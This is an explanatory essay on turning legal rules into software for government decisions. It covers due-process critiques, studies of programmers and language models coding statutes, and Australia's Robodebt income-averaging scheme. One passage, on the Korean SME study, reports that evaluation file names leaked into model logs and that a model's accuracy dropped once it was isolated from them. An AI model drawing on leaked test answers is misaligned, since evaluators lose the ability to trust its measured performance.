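# Legal rules in software and human review before a decision takes effect

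## How a legal rule becomes a program, and where a person can check it

Automated decision-making in public administration is the use of software to apply legal rules to particular people, for example to calculate a benefit, assess a tax debt, keep someone in detention or stop a passenger from boarding a plane. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron traces the American practice to the 1970s, when federal and state agencies began using computers to help officials decide. Thirty years later, the software was making many of the decisions itself. It ended people's food stamps and Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and compared air passengers' names with a list of suspected terrorists.

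Someone has to rewrite the legal text as exact conditions and results that a computer can execute, which is called formalisation. The resulting coded rule may differ from the law. Once the rule is running, the office using it can let its results take effect before anyone has looked at the case. The alternative is prior human review, in which a person with power to change the outcome checks the individual case first. This review takes time and staff, and reviewers do not always notice mistakes. The practical problem is deciding when to require it and what to use instead where it fails.

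### One rule, from statute to effect

Suppose a benefits statute contains the rule "support ends if savings exceed 16,000, unless the office finds this unreasonable". Many real rules have the same structure.

The *text* combines what lawyers call a rule and a standard. The savings limit is a rule because it fixes the outcome in advance, as a speed limit of fifty miles an hour does. The "unless" clause is a standard because it requires someone to judge the outcome from the facts, as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed does. The clause gives the office discretion, meaning legal power to choose among several lawful outcomes according to the circumstances. If a claimant has 17,000 in the bank, the office may stop the support or leave it running, and either choice can be lawful.

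An analyst then writes the *specification*, which sets out what the programmers are to build. The analyst has to settle questions that the statute leaves open, such as whether a joint account counts in full or by half, and which day's balance matters. A claimant may hold 16,400 on the first of the month and 15,700 on the third, after paying rent. Each answer is an interpretation of the law and changes which side of the limit some people fall on.

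The *code* might then look like this:

```
if savings > 16000 and not unreasonable:
    end support
```

The first condition is easy, because `savings` stands for a number that a bank can supply. The second is a blank. `unreasonable` stands for a finding that somebody has yet to make about this claimant, on grounds that nobody has listed. The programmers have several ways out, none of which is a translation:

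- They can drop the clause, and the limit becomes absolute.
- They can replace it with a list of exceptions (injury compensation, say, or money set aside for a funeral), and the list will miss the claimant whose good reason nobody thought of.
- They can train a statistical model on the office's past findings. But somebody still has to fix in advance the threshold at which the model's output triggers a result, as the legal theorist Mireille Hildebrandt (2020), in *Code-Driven Law*, points out about such combinations. And a forecast of what officials usually find is not a finding by the office.
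- They can leave a field for a caseworker to fill in.

Even the last option requires the programmers to make a choice, because the field needs a value until a caseworker fills it in. If they set it to "no", support ends for everyone above the limit whose case no caseworker has considered. The programmers have then decided a point of law, namely whether the office must consider the question in every case or only when a claimant raises it.

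The program then takes in *data*, but only what fits its fields. Citron reports that in 2005 Florida's online application for public assistance made applicants choose their status from a menu with no entry for a relative claiming on a child's behalf, although state law allowed such relatives to claim. People could apply only through this form, and caseworkers could not overrule it. Data from other databases can introduce other errors, such as when a name-matching program attaches a stranger's account to the claimant.

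The program produces an *output*, perhaps a record with the status "ended" and a date. This differs from the *legal effect*, which is a change in someone's rights or duties, such as a debt, a cancelled payment or a detention. In Hildebrandt's example of a sale, the legal effect is that two obligations now exist, one to deliver and one to pay; the delivery and payment themselves are separate. Under the savings rule, the legal effect is the loss of the entitlement, and the missing money follows from that.

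The type of system depends on what happens between the software's output and its effect. If the new status goes straight to the payment system, the result is an automated decision, which is a decision about a particular person that software produces without a human deciding it. If the output goes to a caseworker as a recommendation, which she adopts or rejects, the software is decision support. These labels can mislead, and Hildebrandt asks when a decision taken by a human should still count as automated, for instance because that person did not really understand it or had no power to depart from the software's output.

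### Where a person can check

Diver's *Digisprudence* (2022) identifies two moments when someone can assess code, when its makers produce it and when it operates. For decisions about individuals, operation needs dividing further, because a check may come before or after the decision takes legal effect and may cover all cases or only some.

| Where the check takes place | What the checker works from | Mistakes in the savings example that can come to light | What escapes |
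|---|---|---|---|
| The code, before release | Statute, specification, test cases | The program treats exactly 16,000 as over the limit; the "unless" clause is missing | A wrong bank balance in a real case |
| Every case, before effect | The claimant's file and the program's output | The money is injury compensation; the account belongs to someone else | Faults that leave no trace in the file, and whatever a hurried reviewer lets through |
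| Selected cases, before effect | The files that a selection rule picks out | The same mistakes, in those files | The same mistakes in all the other files |
| A case on request, afterwards | The claimant's complaint and the file | Whatever the claimant knows to complain about | The cases of people who never ask |

Checking the code before release takes little work per case, because one correction applies to every later case. Citron wants agencies to test the program before launch, during implementation and whenever policy changes, using hypothetical cases for which independent policy experts have worked out the expected answers. Colorado skipped most of this testing. It launched its benefits software, the Colorado Benefits Management System, statewide after a pilot of only twenty days in a few counties. The contractor, EDS, had not tested whether the coded rules matched the policy.

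Florida had a person decide the question that most resembles the "unless" clause. The state limited how long people could receive cash assistance but allowed more time in cases of "hardship". A caseworker interviewed the applicant by telephone, decided whether the circumstances amounted to hardship, and typed the answer into the system.

The American "No Fly" programme relied on selection. Software compared passengers' names with a database, and an airline employee or federal official became involved only if a name matched. They could then refer the name to a screening centre for further assessment. Selection saves labour, but the selection rule is also coded and can have its own faults. More than half of the tens of thousands of matches that reached the centre between 2003 and January 2006 were misidentifications. A selection rule can also leave out people whose cases need review. If a benefits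 office reviewed only claimants within 1,000 of the savings limit, nobody would check the claimant with 30,000 in injury compensation.

Later review (reconsideration, appeal or a court challenge after the decision has taken effect) spares the office from checking cases that nobody disputes. For example, some Medicaid systems pay a provider for ten services out of twelve without checking whether exceptional circumstances justify the other two, and leave it to the provider to object. A clinic can usually wait for the difference, but someone living on support may not be able to, and the person harmed by a mistake has to prove it. The federal service that traces parents who owe child support once identified the wrong man for a debt of $206,000. He and his lawyer needed more than two months to convince the district attorney's office in California that he was not the debtor.

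### Three kinds of invisibility

Later review depends on somebody asking for it, and people do not ask about what they cannot see. Three things can be hidden from them, and revealing one may not reveal the others.

An agency may leave the coded rule unpublished. The Texas health commission refused a request for the data model of its benefits system, TIERS, on the ground that source code was not public information. The state's attorney general backed the refusal, finding that release would reveal confidential details about clients. Citron replies that the part of the program that holds the rules contains no such details, though she accepts that trade secrecy may protect code that private firms write. An expert could discover from published code that the program counts joint accounts in full, but not that it used the wrong account for a particular claimant.

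The person may not know that there has been a decision. Notice means telling the affected person what the office is deciding, on what grounds, and how to answer. The Californian and Texan systems stopped benefits without notice, and some people wrongly listed by the child-support service heard nothing before the state took money from their wages. Other decisions are hard to recognize as decisions. For two years Colorado's benefits website sent people who needed emergency help to a telephone line with nine menu options, none of which dealt with food stamps or Medicaid, and callers who gave up had no decision to appeal. Citron writes that one could argue the menu's design determined that no emergency help was available, although federal law required it for food stamps.

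A decision may also come without usable reasons. Colorado's system could display "Eligibility Denied" without indicating whether the reason was income, living arrangements or something else, and one family received seventy-one conflicting notices about its Medicaid in six months. Under the invented rule, a letter saying "your savings are over the limit" would be true but nearly useless if it left out the balance, the date and the account. If it also left out the "unless" clause, the claimant would not know that there was an exception to argue for. Citron proposes an audit trail that records the facts and the coded rule behind each small step of the decision. But Hildebrandt notes that an explanation of the software is not a legal justification of the decision. Even a flawless log of the comparison 16,400 > 16,000 would not show that ending support was reasonable.

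### The argument for technological due process

These failures of notice and record-keeping are part of a larger argument in Citron's article, which starts from two procedures in American law. When an agency acts against someone because of that person's own circumstances, the person can expect notice and a hearing. When it makes a rule for a large number of people, it doesn't hold individual hearings but publishes a proposal, takes public comments and responds to them. Each procedure makes up for the absence of the other. Citron argues in three steps that a coded rule can escape both.

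Programmers alter rules when they write them as code, because programming languages have a smaller vocabulary than human ones, programmers seldom know the policy field, and a yes-or-no question is easier to code than a rule with nested exceptions. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than nine hundred incorrect rules into the Colorado system. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits that no law authorised. The evidence for Colorado is good because the count draws on the state's own notes of its corrections. Citron concedes that Colorado is a worst case, but adds that milder distortions may be more dangerous because nobody would find them. That is plausible, but it doesn't show how common they are.

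**The public cannot comment on the alteration.** If the coded rule departs from the published one and the office applies it to everybody, it works as a new rule and should have gone through publication and comment. Citron argues that this holds even if the agency made a coding mistake and did not mean to make a rule, because courts look at conduct. A federal appeals court once treated a policy statement as a rule because the agency had followed it in about 292 of 300 cases. The parallel is loose, since that agency presumably knew what it was following. Citron also accepts that a plain bug does not call for public comment, because programmers can simply fix it. Comment matters where the code contains a real choice of policy. The Colorado system, for example, made caseworkers record whether a homeless applicant for food stamps was a "beggar", a question with no basis in federal or state policy.

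**Hearing officers may defer to the computer.** The tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias. Claimants are badly placed to correct it, because they often cannot tell whether the error is in the office's record of their facts or in the program's version of the law. This step has the least direct evidence. The studies Citron cites come largely from aviation psychology and human-factors engineering, and did not examine hearing officers. She also points to caseworkers in Colorado, California and Texas, who reviewed and finalised the systems' outputs while vast numbers of wrong decisions went through. Yet the Colorado caseworkers had noticed many errors and entered fictitious data to get round them, and officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds. At least part of the problem was that caseworkers could not change the program.

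Another obstacle at hearings is the cost of having an expert examine the code in front of the hearing officer. American courts decide whether someone is owed extra procedure by weighing its cost against its benefit, under a test from the 1976 case *Mathews v. Eldridge*. Let C be the cost of the expert, b the gain from correcting one wrong decision, and N the number of cases in which the same fault will recur. A court with one claimant in front of it compares C with b. But a corrected program gives the right answer in later cases at almost no further cost, whereas the hundredth ordinary hearing costs about as much as the first. The proper comparison for the expert is therefore between C and N × b. With invented figures of 50,000 for C, 2,000 for b and 5,000 for N, the expert costs 25 times the benefit on the first comparison and 1/200 of it on the second. Citron would discount the later gains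 to their present value.

She does not conclude that a person should check every case, because decision support differs little from an automated decision if reviewers defer to the computer. She instead proposes published source code, testing, audit trails, training for hearing officers about automation bias, and a duty on them to explain any reliance on the computer's findings. She treats discretion in a law as a sign that the agency should not automate the decision. A law leaves discretion when it says an official "may" do something, or when it lets people plead extenuating circumstances that software cannot anticipate. The "unless" clause also leaves discretion of this kind.

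### Enactment, interpretation and application in one stroke

If the programmers make no mistakes, much of the due process argument no longer applies, although Citron would still object that agencies will drift towards policies that are easy to code. Hildebrandt's objection still applies in full. She writes about "code-driven law", meaning legal norms or policies written as computer code, and is concerned with how even accurate code affects the timing of legal judgement.

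Under a written statute, the legislature enacts the words, officials interpret and apply them to a case, and a court makes the final decision on what they mean. She argues that code combines enactment, interpretation and application in "one stroke". When the programmers define savings as the balance on the first of the month, they settle both the meaning of the word and the result for every later claimant. Laurence Diver draws the same contrast in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*. People must interpret a written rule when they apply it, whereas self-executing code changes the state of the world without anyone having to interpret anything first.

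Formalisation requires someone to pick one meaning for each term and exclude the rest, which creates a dilemma for the drafters. They can try to foresee every situation and write a sub-rule for it, but Hildebrandt thinks they are bound to fall short, because people anticipate one another and change what they do in response to measurements and predictions. (Once claimants learn that the first of the month is the measuring day, some will pay their bills the day before.) Or the drafters can allow appeals on grounds such as "unreasonableness", which brings back the ambiguity that the code had removed. The invented rule's own text includes a ground of this kind, which is why half of it is hard to code.

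The claim is strongest for automated decisions with immediate effect. Where software only recommends, a person still applies the rule, at least in name. Hildebrandt also accepts that people can contest the output in court as long as such systems remain under the rule of law. The merger therefore exists in practice, though a court can still make the final decision after the support has stopped. She thinks code-driven law could lead to a surge of litigation and that legislatures might respond by restricting the right to contest, but she offers no figures for this forecast.

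### What speaks for automation

Caseworkers also get the law wrong, and hidden rules existed before software. Citron cites research by Evelyn Brodkin on front-line welfare staff who made their own working policies, without public rulemaking, where official policy was ambiguous or contradictory. American food-stamp law limited unemployed adults without children to three months of help, with six exceptions that led to further exceptions, and a caseworker can overlook those as easily as a programmer can. Some officials are also prejudiced. Citron acknowledges that a coding error will probably help some people and hurt others, while an official with a discriminatory motive harms the same group more consistently.

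Software is also quick and cheap to run. After Florida automated its benefits, it cut the responsible department's staff by 43 percent, and people no longer had to travel to an office. Software can also reach people who would never have applied. For example, a program can match school rolls against benefit records and enrol eligible children for free or cheaper lunches. Having a person review that decision first would mostly delay the lunches, so prior review is needed more when a decision goes against someone.

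A program also treats claimants equally, since two people with 16,400 get the same answer in any office on any day. The agency can log every step and run ten thousand imaginary claimants through the program overnight, which it cannot do with a caseworker. Coding may also improve the statute. Diver describes "rules as code" proposals, in which drafters write the legal text and the program side by side and let each influence the other. If a programmer asks "the balance on which day?" before the bill passes, the legislature can answer in public, which meets part of the complaint about hidden policy choices.

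But an office has to build most of these advantages into its system. The designers of the Colorado and Texas systems could have included audit trails and chose not to. An office also can't assume that software will make fewer errors. Colorado's error rate for food-stamp decisions rose from about 2.9 percent before the new system to 7.4 percent in the year after its launch, when the national rate was 5.5 percent. One state's bad launch two decades ago can't show whether software or staff make more mistakes in general, but it does show that replacing people does not by itself reduce mistakes. Citron prefers well-made automation where consistency matters more than discretion, or where human prejudice is a bigger danger than automation bias.

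*Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* (Ződi and Bódig, 2025), published in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, is a more theoretical reply to the critics. Ződi and Bódig disagree with Hildebrandt, Roger Brownsword and William Lucy, the last of whom has announced the "death of law". They discuss code that makes a rule impossible to break, such as code that uses satellite positioning to keep a golf cart on its permitted path. The golfer no longer has a rule to obey or disobey. Ződi and Bódig argue that human control has moved to the people who design, own and regulate the carts, and that the law can direct its demands at them. They add that much modern law already consists of detailed compliance rules, such as a duty to fit a building with a fire alarm of a certain specification, and that many such rules convert readily into checklists and algorithms. They call talk of code taking over completely "premature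 at best".

They set aside the automation of rule-based decisions, so their reply applies to the savings example only by analogy. Part of it does apply, because the savings limit is close to a compliance rule and an identifiable person chose the measuring day. The law can therefore hold that person or their employer responsible for the choice, but the claimant still needs a way to reach them. In Colorado, state programmers wrote the tables of coded rules and EDS built the engine that ran them. A claimant who lost her support there would have had to find out whether the error was in the tables, the engine or a caseworker's typing before she knew whom to hold responsible.

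## What happens when programmers and language models translate law into code

Citron's count of corrections in Colorado shows that programmers coded wrong rules, but not how the mistakes arose or whether more careful programmers would have avoided them. Several researchers have since studied the translation of law into code by giving the same legal text to several people or language models and comparing the resulting programs.

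### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues tested how programmers would code speed limits, which look like the easiest kind of law to code because a driver either exceeds the posted number or does not. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* reports that 52 programmers did the task without collaborating. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) identifies them as third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy. They had two weeks to write a program that found violations and issued mock tickets, using speeds that a Toyota Prius's on-board computer had recorded during an hour-long commute and realistic speed limits that the researchers had entered by hand. One group had to follow the letter of the law, another its intent,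 and a third a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked.

The Oxford Uehiro Centre reports that the number of tickets for this one drive ranged from zero to a separate ticket for every recorded speed above the limit. Some students, especially in the group following the letter of the law, found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would.

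The programs can differ this much even if every programmer reads the limit correctly. The programmers had to decide how much tolerance to allow (officers commonly ignore the first 5 to 10 miles per hour) and whether a long stretch of speeding is one offence or many. The result also depends on how often the system samples the speed. An invented example has nine readings on a road with a limit of 55 miles per hour: 54, 56, 57, 58, 54, 61, 66, 67, 54.

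| What counts as one offence | Tickets, using every reading | Tickets, using every third reading |
|---|---|---|
| Each reading above 55 | 6 | 2 |
| Each unbroken run above 55 | 2 | 1 |
| Each reading more than 10 over the limit | 2 | 1 |
| Each unbroken run more than 10 over the limit | 1 | 1 |

With a tolerance of 15, every cell would be zero. In the second row, the less frequent readings (54, 58, 66) miss the moment when the driver slowed to 54, so two offences are counted as one. A statute that says only "do not exceed 55" doesn't determine which count is correct. Shay and colleagues concluded that programmers' interpretations can vary widely unless the legislature or the police take precautions, such as writing a specification and testing the program rigorously.

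### Adding a lawyer

A common proposal is to pair programmers with lawyers. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, tried this with part of the US Bankruptcy Code. Bankruptcy releases people from many of their debts, but the excerpt lists debts that survive it, including child support, alimony, student loans and debts arising from fraud. Student loans survive unless repaying them would cause "undue hardship". Fifteen teams had up to five hours to build a web tool that asked users about their debts and predicted whether the excerpt applied. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student.

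Courts agree that each debt needs separate assessment, so this part of the law needs no interpretation. Yet only two of the fifteen teams, one of the nine without a lawyer and one of the six with a lawyer, built a tool that gave correct and complete advice on all three kinds of debt. Fifteen teams are too few to show whether a lawyer helps somewhat, but the results show that a clear rule and a lawyer on the team do not guarantee correct advice. Some programmers believed that a fraudster could escape his debts by taking out a student loan. Others thought that anyone who had ever paid child support could not file for bankruptcy. None of the participants recognised the errors in their own tools.

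In the mixed teams, the law students mostly understood the statute, and the errors arose when they conveyed it to the programmers. Their outlines or flowcharts often failed to specify what the program should do after a "yes" answer, and the programmers treated them as final. One law student noticed that the program jumped to the wrong question, but the programmer answered that any problem lay in the questions, and the team changed nothing. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing.

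The hardship clause has the same structure as the "unless" clause in the savings rule, and the teams handled it in some of the same ways. One programmer left it out, so the tool treated every student loan as surviving bankruptcy. Six of the teams without a lawyer repeated the phrase and left users to work out what it meant, and two borrowed a definition from an unrelated area of law. Five of the six law students found the tests that judges use but interpreted them strictly to get definite answers, so their tools overstated how harsh the law is. The sixth referred the user to an attorney.

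The participants were students working for an afternoon, without the budget or engineering standards of a large firm. Escher and colleagues liken these conditions to those of nonprofits and legal hackathons and warn against extending the results to large commercial projects. The one successful mixed team suggests that useful pairing involves continued exchange, which is a much stronger safeguard than having a lawyer explain the statute once and leave. The law student on that team asked what each program file did, kept returning to the statute, and eventually wrote the instructions as "if" and "else if" conditions. The programmer asked about the court cases.

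Coders with legal training also differ from one another. In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2024) had legally trained participants separately code selected provisions of the Australian Copyright Act 1968, and measured agreement by how similar the participants' rules were. Combining manual and automated checks, which focused on whether the coders followed the programming language and its conventions, raised the similarity significantly, though difficulties of interpretation remained. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) summarizes an earlier study by the same group, in which coders diverged unless they first agreed on key terms.

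Similarity is useful when several people code different parts of one statute, because their parts have to fit together. But it doesn't measure correctness, since coders who all agree beforehand to count joint accounts in full will write matching programs even if a court would count half. Witt and colleagues therefore also want coders to compare their rules with existing legal doctrine early in the work and regularly afterwards.

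### Language models as translators

According to anecdotal reports, a proficient coder can translate only four or five pages of legal text into code a day by hand. Language models produce a draft in seconds, and recent studies have measured how good these drafts are.

In *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, Graus (2026) tested GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, on the Dutch Environment and Planning Act, which regulates activities such as building and discharging water. Citizens can check whether they need a permit on a government website, which uses decision models written by experts. Each decision model is a set of linked tables of "when X, then Y" rules. Graus gave GPT-5.1 the legal articles behind 95 of these models and one worked example, and asked it to write the tables. In the versions of the task where it performed better, GPT-5.1 also received a list of the decision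 model's questions and possible outputs.

Graus could run 58 of the models on every combination of answers, a total of 13,080 cases. On average, the generated tables gave the same result as the official ones in 51 to 53 percent of a model's cases. The average was about 60 percent for models that check whether an application is complete, but only 40 to 43 percent for models that decide whether someone needs a permit at all. Results varied a great deal across the five attempts at each model. When only the best attempt at each model was counted, a third of the models matched the official version in every case, and half matched in at least 90 percent. An office with no official model for comparison would not know which attempt was best.

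GPT-5.1 is now about a year old, and Graus switched off its step-by-step reasoning, so current models would probably score higher. The measure also gives a rare combination of answers the same weight as a common one. For example, the operator of a wind turbine must notify the authorities only if the turbine generates electricity, has a rotor wider than two metres, is not in the North Sea and is not part of a farm of three or more. These four conditions give sixteen combinations of yes-or-no answers, and only one triggers the duty. A program that always answered "no duty" would score 15 out of 16, or 94 percent, but would be wrong for every operator who has the duty.

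Reading the code is not a reliable check either. One generated model for wind-turbine noise had nearly the same structure as the official one but agreed with it on only 30 percent of cases. A generated model for alarm installations looked quite different, with two decision tables where the experts had used nine, but agreed with theirs on every case. In a much smaller test, Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked GPT-4 to translate four legal statements into a formal notation. Three of the translations ran and looked right but encoded the wrong rule. Two of those three placed a duty on the wrong people, although one of the two had the correct expectation in its own comments. GPT-4 is several generations old, so its failure rate is weak evidence about current models, but a quick reading of the code would miss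 errors like these.

### Grading against someone else's answers

Graus had official models for comparison. Researchers usually have to write the correct answers themselves, and a program can then score well by matching their interpretation of the law. Bae instead used statements that Korean listed companies make in their annual reports about whether they count as small or medium enterprises, a status that brings tax and procurement benefits. Bae collected 10,901 such statements from 1,677 companies for 2015 to 2023 and compared them with the results coded rules would have given.

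The case is hard because of the dates. Korea changed its size limits in 2015, but a transitional provision let companies that had qualified under the old limits keep their status until 31 March 2018. A company that exceeded the new limits could therefore still be a small or medium enterprise in March 2017. The provision is in an addendum, which the official edition prints after the main text of the decree and keeps there long after it has expired. Bae first coded the law by hand. The code matched 83 to 86 percent of the companies' statements for 2015 to 2017 without the addendum, and 89 to 90 percent with it. Applying the 2025 revenue limits to all the earlier years changed the size test's agreement by only half a percentage point.

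Four language models then wrote rules for the same task: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B. Bae varied how much of the law they received. Gemini's results over all years were:

| Law that Gemini received | Agreement with Bae's own rule | Agreement with the companies' statements |
|---|---|---|
| Provisions found by Bae's search program, including addenda | 98.9% | 89.0% |
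| A fixed list of the main provisions, in the version for the right date | 96.8% | 88.4% |
| None | 93.9% | 86.6% |

About 66 percent of the statements report the status, so a program that always answered "yes" would score 66. Gemini appears to have nearly solved the task in the first column, where it scores five points higher with the fuller set of provisions than with none. Against the companies' statements, that gain is less than half as large. It would shrink somewhat in any case, because a program that copies Bae's rule faithfully also copies its mistakes. Bae had planned in advance to compare the fuller set with the fixed list, and neither was better across all four models.

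The addendum could still determine the result. For companies it covered in 2015, Claude Opus 5.5's rules agreed with 93.5 percent of statements when the model had the fuller set of provisions, and with 34.8 percent when it had the fixed list. Given only the current law, Gemini wrote a rule that treated the older companies as having just outgrown the limits and gave them the ordinary three-year grace period. This produced the right status until 2018, but for the wrong legal reason. A test that compares only outcomes would pass the rule for those years, but a notice based on the rule would cite the wrong provision.

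The companies' statements are self-assessments and can be wrong, since a company may misread the law or repeat last year's sentence. Bae's rule also left out the test of whether a company is independent of a larger group, which explains about a third of a sample of the remaining mismatches. The comparison is still worth making because it can reveal a misreading that the coder and the grader share.

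Bae also found that tests need to keep the models from accessing the answers. In a first round, which Bae discarded, the names of evaluation files appeared in 33 of 78 logs. When given no law, Gemini named the correct revenue limit every time in that round, but only 60 percent of the time once Bae isolated the model.

### Better drafting, better languages, better tests

Most proposals for improving translation try either to settle the choices earlier or to make them easier to find. "Rules as code", the parallel drafting of statute and program, tries to settle them earlier. McBride and Diver, in *COHUBICOL Research Study on Computational Law*, rank such work by its impact on the law. Marking up legal texts so that machines can read their structure has the least impact, followed by logic checks and parallel drafting, then special languages and laws that are digital from the start.

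Parallel drafting would have helped with the speed limit, because a legislature can fix a tolerance and define a single offence. It helps less where the law deliberately leaves a judgement open. Bae gives the example of German hospitals, which must reach a minimum number of certain procedures to be entitled to perform them. Insurers review this entitlement under a standard of "justified substantial doubts". Over four years of decisions, the share of sites below the minimum that were nevertheless entitled rose from 34 to 64 percent. A program containing only the minimum would have excluded all of these sites, even if it had been drafted alongside the law.

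Catala, a programming language that Denis Merigoux and colleagues developed in France, addresses a different problem. Statutes often state a general rule in one place and its exceptions many pages later, whereas ordinary programs tend to gather all the conditions in one spot. A lawyer then can't check the code against the statute article by article. Catala programs place each piece of code directly under the provision it implements, and the language has a built-in way of stating exceptions. In simplified form, an invented statute on savings would look like this:

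```
Section 3. Support ends if savings exceed 16,000.
    support ends if savings > 16000

Section 9. Section 3 does not apply to compensation for injury.
    exception to Section 3:
    support continues if savings are injury compensation
```

If the legislature repeals Section 9, the programmer deletes the code beneath it and the general rule applies again. M++, a language for French tax law, also follows the tax code "section by section, clause by clause", according to *Programming Languages and Law* (2022). According to Bae's survey of earlier work, a Catala version of French family benefits matched the official calculator and exposed a rule that another program, OpenFisca, had left out. But with housing benefits, finding the small interpretive choices in the code took legal analysis and interviews. Linking a line of code to its article shows a lawyer where to look, but someone still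 has to notice that the line could have been written differently.

Testing before release can find some of these choices automatically. The simplest method, which Citron recommends, is to run the software on a set of cases with known answers. Mlang, a system that runs the French tax rules, passed all 476 usable cases in the tax administration's test collection for 2018. Such a collection covers only the situations its writers thought of. When nobody knows the right answer, testers can check relations that ought to hold, though these also depend on someone's reading of the law. For example, Bae checked whether a company far below every limit qualified.

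Another method needs no answer key. Two teams, or two language models, code the same text independently, and a solver searches for inputs on which the programs give different results. Bae reports that Vernie and Grabmair did this in 2026 with language models' versions of EU provisions. For the savings rule, the solver might produce the case of a claimant with a joint account of 20,000, whose support ends in one program and continues in the other. A lawyer can then determine whether support should end in that case before the program decides any real ones. The method misses errors that both programs share, which are a real risk if both come from the same language model.

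### Would caseworkers agree more?

These experiments show that programmers make legal choices when they write code. But none of the experiments gave the same files to a group of officials and measured how often the officials agreed, so they can't show that officials would decide the cases better than software.

People may not apply a legal rule consistently. Police officers can write down a slower speed than they measured, and nearly a third of speeding citations in Florida are for exactly nine miles per hour over the limit. American judges apply two different tests of "undue hardship", depending on where the court sits. The Korean companies also applied one sentence of law in two ways. The 2014 addendum does not clearly settle whether the companies it protected could have a further grace period after March 2018. The two readings give different results for 189 of the annual statements, of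 which 130 fit the reading without a further grace period and 59 fit the other. The split was close to even until Bae corrected errors in the data. The companies had an interest in the outcome, so they are an imperfect stand-in for caseworkers.

Programmers' mistakes spread differently from caseworkers' mistakes. Suppose that 30 percent of programmers and 30 percent of caseworkers would wrongly count a joint account in full. If a hundred caseworkers share the claims, about 30 percent of claimants with joint accounts get the wrong result. If one programmer decides for everybody, there is a 30 percent chance that all of these claimants get the wrong result and a 70 percent chance that none do. The expected number of wrong decisions is the same in both cases. The programmer's mistake is easier to correct but can be harder to notice, because no claimant can point to a neighbour in the same position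 who got a different result.

Agreement scores also don't capture the leniency and incompleteness of human enforcement. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, argue that legislatures wrote many laws on the unstated assumption that officers would be lenient and would not catch everyone. A program that issues a ticket for every reading above the limit may therefore follow the text of the law and still produce a result the legislature never expected. They propose that an agency automating one part of the process keep human judgement in another, for example by letting cameras detect violations while a person decides whether to punish them. Programmers can code some leniency in advance. Red-light cameras, for example, often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, but it is the same for an inattentive driver as for one making way for an ambulance.

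## Robodebt: Australian welfare debts raised without a human inquiry

Robodebt was an Australian government programme that ran from 2015 to 2019 and claimed money back from people who had supposedly earned more than they declared while on benefits. The software largely did what officials had specified, but the law did not allow the calculation they had chosen, whereas in Colorado programmers had coded the state's rules wrongly. The fullest account comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes. The legal blog barnoldlaw (2023) reproduces its overview in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*.

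### What officers used to find out

People on income support in Australia declare their earnings to Centrelink, the government's welfare service, and their payment for each fortnight depends on what they earned then. Employers report earnings to the Australian Taxation Office, but they don't have to report when in the financial year someone earned the money. The two records can therefore differ even if nobody was overpaid.

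Before Robodebt, the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, treated a discrepancy as a reason to investigate. Each year it picked about 20,000 files with large discrepancies and strong signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file and contacted the recipient. The Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, part of a Senate committee's report, explains that if this did not settle the matter, the officer asked the employer for dated income data to verify when the recipient had earned the money. The department could claim a debt only after these steps.

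Robodebt removed this inquiry. The department sent recipients the tax office's figure and the employer's stated period of work, and told them to go online to explain the difference. The software divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights in that period if the recipient did not reply, gave an explanation the department did not accept, or confirmed online that the figure was right. Wherever the average was too high for the benefit the person had received, the department raised a debt and could add a 10 percent penalty. It then deducted money from current benefits, took tax refunds or sent debt collectors.

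Officials had reason to expect that many people would not reply, because only about 40 percent of recipients had made contact in pilots in 2015. The department wrote to former recipients at old postal addresses, or through online accounts that they might have stopped checking years before. It left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to answer online. Those who answered might need to document earnings from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's April 2017 report, *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, includes in its appendices the department's standard debt letter for cases with "no customer contact". By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system.

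### How averaging creates a debt

Suppose someone earns 2,000 dollars in each of 13 fortnights, loses the job, and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit with no earnings. The employer correctly reports 26,000 dollars for the year. Averaging divides this by 26 and assigns 1,000 dollars to every fortnight, including those in which the person earned nothing.

The size of the resulting debt depends on the benefit formula. An invented formula, simpler than the real one, pays 600 dollars a fortnight and withdraws 50 cents for each dollar earned above 200:

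```
benefit = 600                            if income is 200 or less
benefit = 600 - 0.5 × (income - 200)     if income is above 200
          (never less than 0)
```

The person received 600 dollars in each fortnight on benefit, which is correct for an income of zero, so they owe nothing. For an income of 1,000 dollars, however, the formula gives 600 − 0.5 × 800 = 200. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of 400 dollars a fortnight, which comes to 5,200 dollars over 13 fortnights, or 5,720 with the penalty.

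Under the same formula, averaging can also produce the right debt or miss a real one:

| What happened during the year | True debt | Debt by averaging, before penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Earned 2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then nothing for 13 on benefit | 0 | 5,200 |
| On benefit all year, earned 1,000 every fortnight, declared 200 | 10,400 | 10,400 |
| On benefit all year, earned 400 in 13 fortnights and nothing in the others, declared nothing | 1,300 | 0 |

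In the second row, averaging gives the correct result because the person earned the same amount every fortnight. In the third, it spreads the earnings over so many fortnights that no fortnight's share exceeds the 200 dollars that the formula excludes. Averaging can therefore be more lenient than the lawful calculation as well as stricter.

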